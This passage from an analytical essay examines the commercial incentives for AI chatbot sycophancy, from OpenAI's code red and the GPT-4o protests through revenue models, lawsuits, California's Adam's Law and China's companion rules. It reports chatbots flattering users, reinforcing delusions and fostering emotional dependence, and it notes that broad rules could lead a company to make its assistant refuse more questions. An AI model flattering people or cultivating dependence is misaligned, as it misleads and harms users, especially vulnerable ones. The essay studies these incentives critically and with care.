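Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality*, the memo called for a faster, more reliable and more personalised ChatGPT that could answer a wider range of questions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman also wanted better use of user signals, the kind of data used in the LUPO training described earlier. OpenAI postponed other projects, including advertising and AI agents for health and shopping. In *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025), Lightcap,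 the chief operating officer, described the alert as an ordinary way of "forcing company focus".

A company can make an assistant faster and more reliable without making it flatter users. Personalisation and user signals are riskier, given that Williams and colleagues' model readily learned to target susceptible users. The code red suggests that a company under pressure will return to user signals even after they have caused it trouble, but it doesn't show that OpenAI decided to accept more sycophancy.

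The competitive threat also looked different from the one in the fourth claim. Google's Gemini 3 had just won wide praise, and some prominent users thought it outperformed ChatGPT. Altman responded in his memo that a forthcoming reasoning model beat Gemini 3. The companies were competing on ability, where a better answer is usually both more honest and more popular.

### The GPT-4o protests

Some customers want the older, more agreeable behaviour. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to remove GPT-4o, but users protested so strongly that Altman agreed within days to keep it for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and the protests resumed. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a user who wrote that any model can say "I love you" but only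 GPT-4o "made me feel it". Others complained that GPT-5.2 was cold and had guardrails that discouraged such relationships.

By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025 instead would give 800,000.

The percentage understates how much these people mattered commercially, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. But some of the people who protested may not have cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI retired the model anyway, so it presumably judged that it could afford to lose the customers who would leave.

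OpenAI also tried to give users some of what they missed by letting them choose a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If users miss warmth, these settings could satisfy them without making the chatbot much less honest, since Cheng and colleagues found that a chatbot's tone can vary separately from how much it agrees with users. But Kirk and colleagues' model became more sycophantic as they made it friendlier, so a company that adds a warmth control needs to test for sycophancy at each setting.

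### Growth after the cut

The best-known evidence against the third premise is that ChatGPT kept growing after sycophancy in live use fell by around 70% with GPT-5. Tech.eu published *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* in October 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's total weekly users at 1.2 billion by late September 2026.

A large cut in sycophancy evidently didn't make OpenAI's user numbers collapse. But the growth could have hidden a smaller loss, because OpenAI also released more capable models during those months and more people were taking up AI. Users rose from 800 million to 1.2 billion in eleven months, an average of about 3.8% a month. If less flattery had driven away 2% of users, OpenAI would have lost about 24 million people. That is only about two weeks' growth, so nobody could see the loss in the published totals.

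Executives could therefore worry about the safer chatbot in the same month they announced a record audience. In the audience totals, a person who asks one question a week also counts the same as a subscriber who relies on ChatGPT all day. The totals don't show whether sycophancy stayed at GPT-5's level as OpenAI adjusted its later models' personalities.

A randomised test would provide much better evidence. OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy in early A/B tests, so it could also have compared how often users of the old and new models came back. Its safety report gives the sycophancy result but not that comparison, which would still mix the effect of less flattery with the effects of every other change in GPT-5. The HH test has the same weakness.

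A cleaner test would randomly assign users to two versions of one model that differed only in the penalty on undeserved agreement. If 80% of users normally return the following week, a company that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 percentage points in that rate would need about 627,000 users in each group. The total, 1.25 million, is only around 0.1% of OpenAI's audience.

How long a test runs matters more than how many users it includes. A flattered user may take months to discover that a business plan was hopeless, and some users who dislike a frank answer will later be grateful for it. A one-week test would record the disappointment but miss most of the later regret and gratitude, so it would tend to overstate how much a company loses by making its assistant honest.

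### How the company earns its money

The third claim, that departures cost revenue, depends on who pays and for what.

| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | When flattery could pay | When honesty could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Sign-ups and renewals | The subscriber never discovers that the advice was poor | The subscriber can see that the advice worked |
| Advertising | More frequent and longer use | Agreeable chats keep people in the product | Advertisers or users stop trusting it |
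| Business customers | Contracts and use at work | Staff who like the tool influence the purchase | Errors cost the buyer money |
| Companion apps | Lasting attachment | Users pay to feel understood | Users or parents leave after harm becomes visible |

OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its goals with those of its users. If ChatGPT genuinely helps people, it wrote in August 2025, they will want it to do more for them and "decide to subscribe for the long haul". A flat fee does weaken one bad incentive, since the company gains nothing directly from dragging a conversation out. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company 2 cents to run. After running costs, the company keeps $19 if the subscriber has 50 conversations and $10 if they have 500.

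But people renew subscriptions because they think the assistant has helped, so subscriptions reward something close to delayed satisfaction, which also fails to reflect errors the user never discovers.

With advertising, a company can profit from every extra conversation. If free users see adverts worth 3 cents per conversation and the running cost is still 2 cents, the company earns 50 cents a month from a person who has 50 conversations and $5 from a person who has 500. Adverts create a second pressure on honesty, because an assistant could please an advertiser by recommending a product that its own information suggests is unsuitable.

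Altman once called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Gizmodo, but OpenAI was reportedly testing several kinds of advert by late 2025. In August 2025 the company had written that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks. Its Model Spec forbids models from pursuing revenue as a goal. These rules restrict what a model may aim for in a conversation, but managers who need advertising revenue can still choose, between two acceptable models, the one that people use more.

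Selling to businesses gives a company its strongest commercial reason to make an assistant honest. An employer pays for its employees' mistakes, can test several assistants before buying, and gains little if staff spend longer chatting. Nolan reports that Anthropic had become a favourite among businesses, particularly software engineers, because of its coding tools and its reputation for safety. We can't tell from this how much the reputation contributed, but it evidently doesn't deter such customers.

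Business buyers mainly penalize vendors for errors they can see. They will notice a failed program, but an assistant that praises every manager's strategy may do well in the staff satisfaction survey. Some companies also use assistants to sell to their own customers. A retailer might pay more for an assistant that exaggerates, which would bring back the incentive that El and Zou simulated.

Companies that make companion apps have the least reason to make them frank, since they sell attachment. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites industry estimates that China's companion market reached 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025, and a prediction that it could pass 120 billion yuan by 2027. Users aged 18 to 24 make up about 65% of the market.

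The third premise is therefore most plausible for companion apps and ad-funded products, and least plausible for tools whose buyers can check the work. A company such as OpenAI sells to several of these markets and may use closely related models across them, so a preference learned in one market could affect the others.

### Raising the price of sycophancy

Courts and governments can change this calculation by making sycophancy expensive. If flattery added 1% to a company's $20 billion annual revenue, the company would gain $200 million a year. An expected penalty much smaller than that wouldn't deter a company that cared only about money.

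Legal measures also differ in whether they reach the training reward or only its effects.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main target | Does it address reward signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter | Sent in December 2025, without legal force | Training, staff incentives, testing and outputs | Yes, by name |
| State suits against OpenAI | Florida sued in June 2026 and eight other states in October | Design, marketing and harm to users | Indirectly, through claims about design |
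| Claims against Character.AI | Company bankrupt, sale subject to court approval | Harm to users, especially minors | Not directly |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure and suicide prevention | No |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026, with most duties starting in July 2027 | Outputs and product design for children | Indirectly |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Emotional dependence | Partly, through limits on training data |

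### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI. Citing Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study and OpenAI's own post-mortem, they explained that relying too heavily on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward can make a model more sycophantic. They warned that sycophantic outputs might break existing laws on defective products and unfair or deceptive practices.

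Several of their requests concern the causes of sycophancy. They asked companies to:

- separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety;
- tie the performance targets of staff and leaders to safety outcomes, not just to growth or revenue;
- train the people who provide human feedback to recognise sycophancy;
- publish the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations after finding sycophantic outputs.

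The request about performance targets applies directly to release decisions like OpenAI's in April 2025. If a manager's bonus depends only on usage, good usage figures will usually outweigh testers' concerns. But none of the letter's requests would require companies to stop training on clicks or to cap the weight clicks are given, so a company could meet them all while keeping a strong approval reward.

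The letter also defines a "delusional output" as anything false or likely to mislead, including humanlike behaviour. This definition covers both an honest mistake about a tax deadline and confirmation of a user's paranoia. A company that took it literally might reduce both by making its assistant refuse more questions.

Such letters have no legal force, but they put a warning on record that can strengthen a later lawsuit, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. Florida and five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 are listed as signatories in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

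### Lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI first, arguing that the company built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to maximise engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

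OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more safeguards. It released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the October complaints may predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states answer that the current product isn't clearly safer.

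These complaints describe the third premise almost exactly, but the remedies could leave training unchanged. Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe, restrict its use of children's data, and declare its conduct a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI could rewrite its marketing and add parental consent without changing a reward model.

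The money at stake may matter more. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and disgorgement (giving up profits made from unlawful conduct). At $10,000 each, 20,000 violations would cancel the $200 million gain in the example above. How easily the state could reach that number depends on whether a court counts each user, each conversation or each misleading advert as one violation.

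Such cases can be expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also accepted stronger child-safety measures, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has likewise said that it wants rules for the whole industry.

A company has a commercial reason to ask for a honesty rule that binds every company. Suppose two rivals have 100 million users each, and either would lose 5 million to the other if only its own assistant became franker. If both assistants become franker, neither company loses users to the other, though some people may give up chatbots altogether. A shared rule therefore removes most of the competitive disadvantage, while a judgment against a single company leaves its rivals free to attract the users who miss being flattered.

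Lawsuits can also reveal facts that companies don't publish. The private suits against OpenAI mostly claim that it released GPT-4o too early in May 2024 despite internal warnings about sycophancy, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Lawyers pursuing that claim have reason to demand test results and messages about the release. Those records could show how the company weighed usage against the warnings, even if a case fails.

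Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over $1 billion, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* called Kentucky's complaint a "template for nationwide state enforcement". Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval.

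The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, since companion apps can also fail for ordinary business reasons. But the bankruptcy does show that users' attachment doesn't guarantee commercial success. The platform will keep running under its new owner, so the bankruptcy hasn't ended the business model. People with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what they are owed, so the threat of damages may restrain a small companion app less than it restrains OpenAI.

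### California

California came close to regulating engagement directly. An early version of SB 243 would have required companion chatbot operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers dropped that clause. The California Legislature recorded that late amendments also replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and that the bill lost some supporters as a result.

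The version in force since January 2026 instead requires operators to tell people that they are talking to AI when they might think otherwise, and to maintain a suicide-prevention protocol. A companion chatbot could meet both requirements and still flatter its users. Users can seek damages of at least $1,000 for violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

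Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes further for users under 18. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). They must also try to stop it from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

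Other provisions reduce what a company can gain from a child's attachment. By default, a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Once a child reaches the daily limit, more flattery can't keep them chatting that day. The operator must also switch off push notifications and, with an exception for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

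The law doesn't require a particular training method. An operator could penalise flattery in training, filter replies afterwards or add an instruction to the system prompt. The wording also covers only part of honesty, because a chatbot could agree with a child's mistaken belief without praising anyone. But operators must assess the risks to children before they release a substantially modified chatbot, and they must let independent auditors examine its safeguards.

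Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companions. They explain that an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Adults could therefore benefit from those protections if a company chose not to check ages. A company that excludes minors escapes most of the duties, as Anthropic does by not allowing users under 18, according to Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

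OpenAI supported the bill after negotiating over it, although a year earlier it had argued against state regulation of AI. The rule may cost the company little, since children are a minority of its users and its rivals must follow the rule too. A similar rule for adults would test that support more.

### China

China's rules do cover adults. The Interim Measures for AI human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, prohibit providers from "excessively catering to users" and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must not design a service to replace real social contact, and they must let users leave without prolonging the conversation to keep them there. They must also show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

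The rules also require providers to get a user's separate consent, or have another legal basis, before they train a model on sensitive personal information from chats. This could keep some of the most intimate conversations out of a reward model, which is where the evidence for sycophancy is strongest. But the requirement is meant to protect privacy, so a provider with consent can still reward the model for whatever keeps the person talking.

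The rules do not cover work assistants, question-and-answer services or educational tools unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. They would probably not cover a chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan, although the plan's owner might lose more than someone who enjoys an affectionate companion chatbot.

The largest fine that Latham & Watkins lists is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which a large company could pay with a few minutes' revenue. Suspension of a service or its removal from app stores is a much greater threat. By mid-July, ByteDance and Alibaba had shut down user-created personas on Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. Tencent had already done the same on Yuanbao.

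Removing personas was quicker than deciding how much catering to users is excessive. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller services kept running, so some of the demand moved. Just Security also points out that the required safety assessment doesn't score emotional dependence separately. It covers usage time, from which a regulator can only guess at dependence. A provider could pass the assessment without measuring whether its model flatters people.

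### Disclosure of what the product is optimised for

All these measures would work better if outsiders knew what companies reward. In July 2025, OpenAI hadn't disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide when to release a model, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The brief asks who approved the April update, what score it needed and how the company tested its fixes. In August, OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 but didn't say what score would have stopped the launch.

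A company could disclose which user signals it uses in training, which usage figures count in its release decisions, and how removing those user signals changes the model's behaviour on prompts where honesty and approval conflict. These facts would be more useful than a list of reward weights, which would reveal little without the scale of each score. An outside auditor could check the disclosures without publishing the details that competitors want.

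Disclosure would change a company's incentives mainly if buyers and regulators acted on it. A business could refuse to buy a model whose sycophancy rate was too high, and a court could compare a company's marketing with its internal targets. Ordinary users are less likely to respond, since many of them mistake flattery for honesty. A company could also train its model to score well on the published test while the model went on flattering people elsewhere.

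The return rates from a randomised test of a less sycophantic model would be especially valuable. If the loss of users were negligible, companies would have no commercial excuse for keeping the flattery. If it were large, regulators could estimate how big a penalty would make honesty more profitable than flattery.
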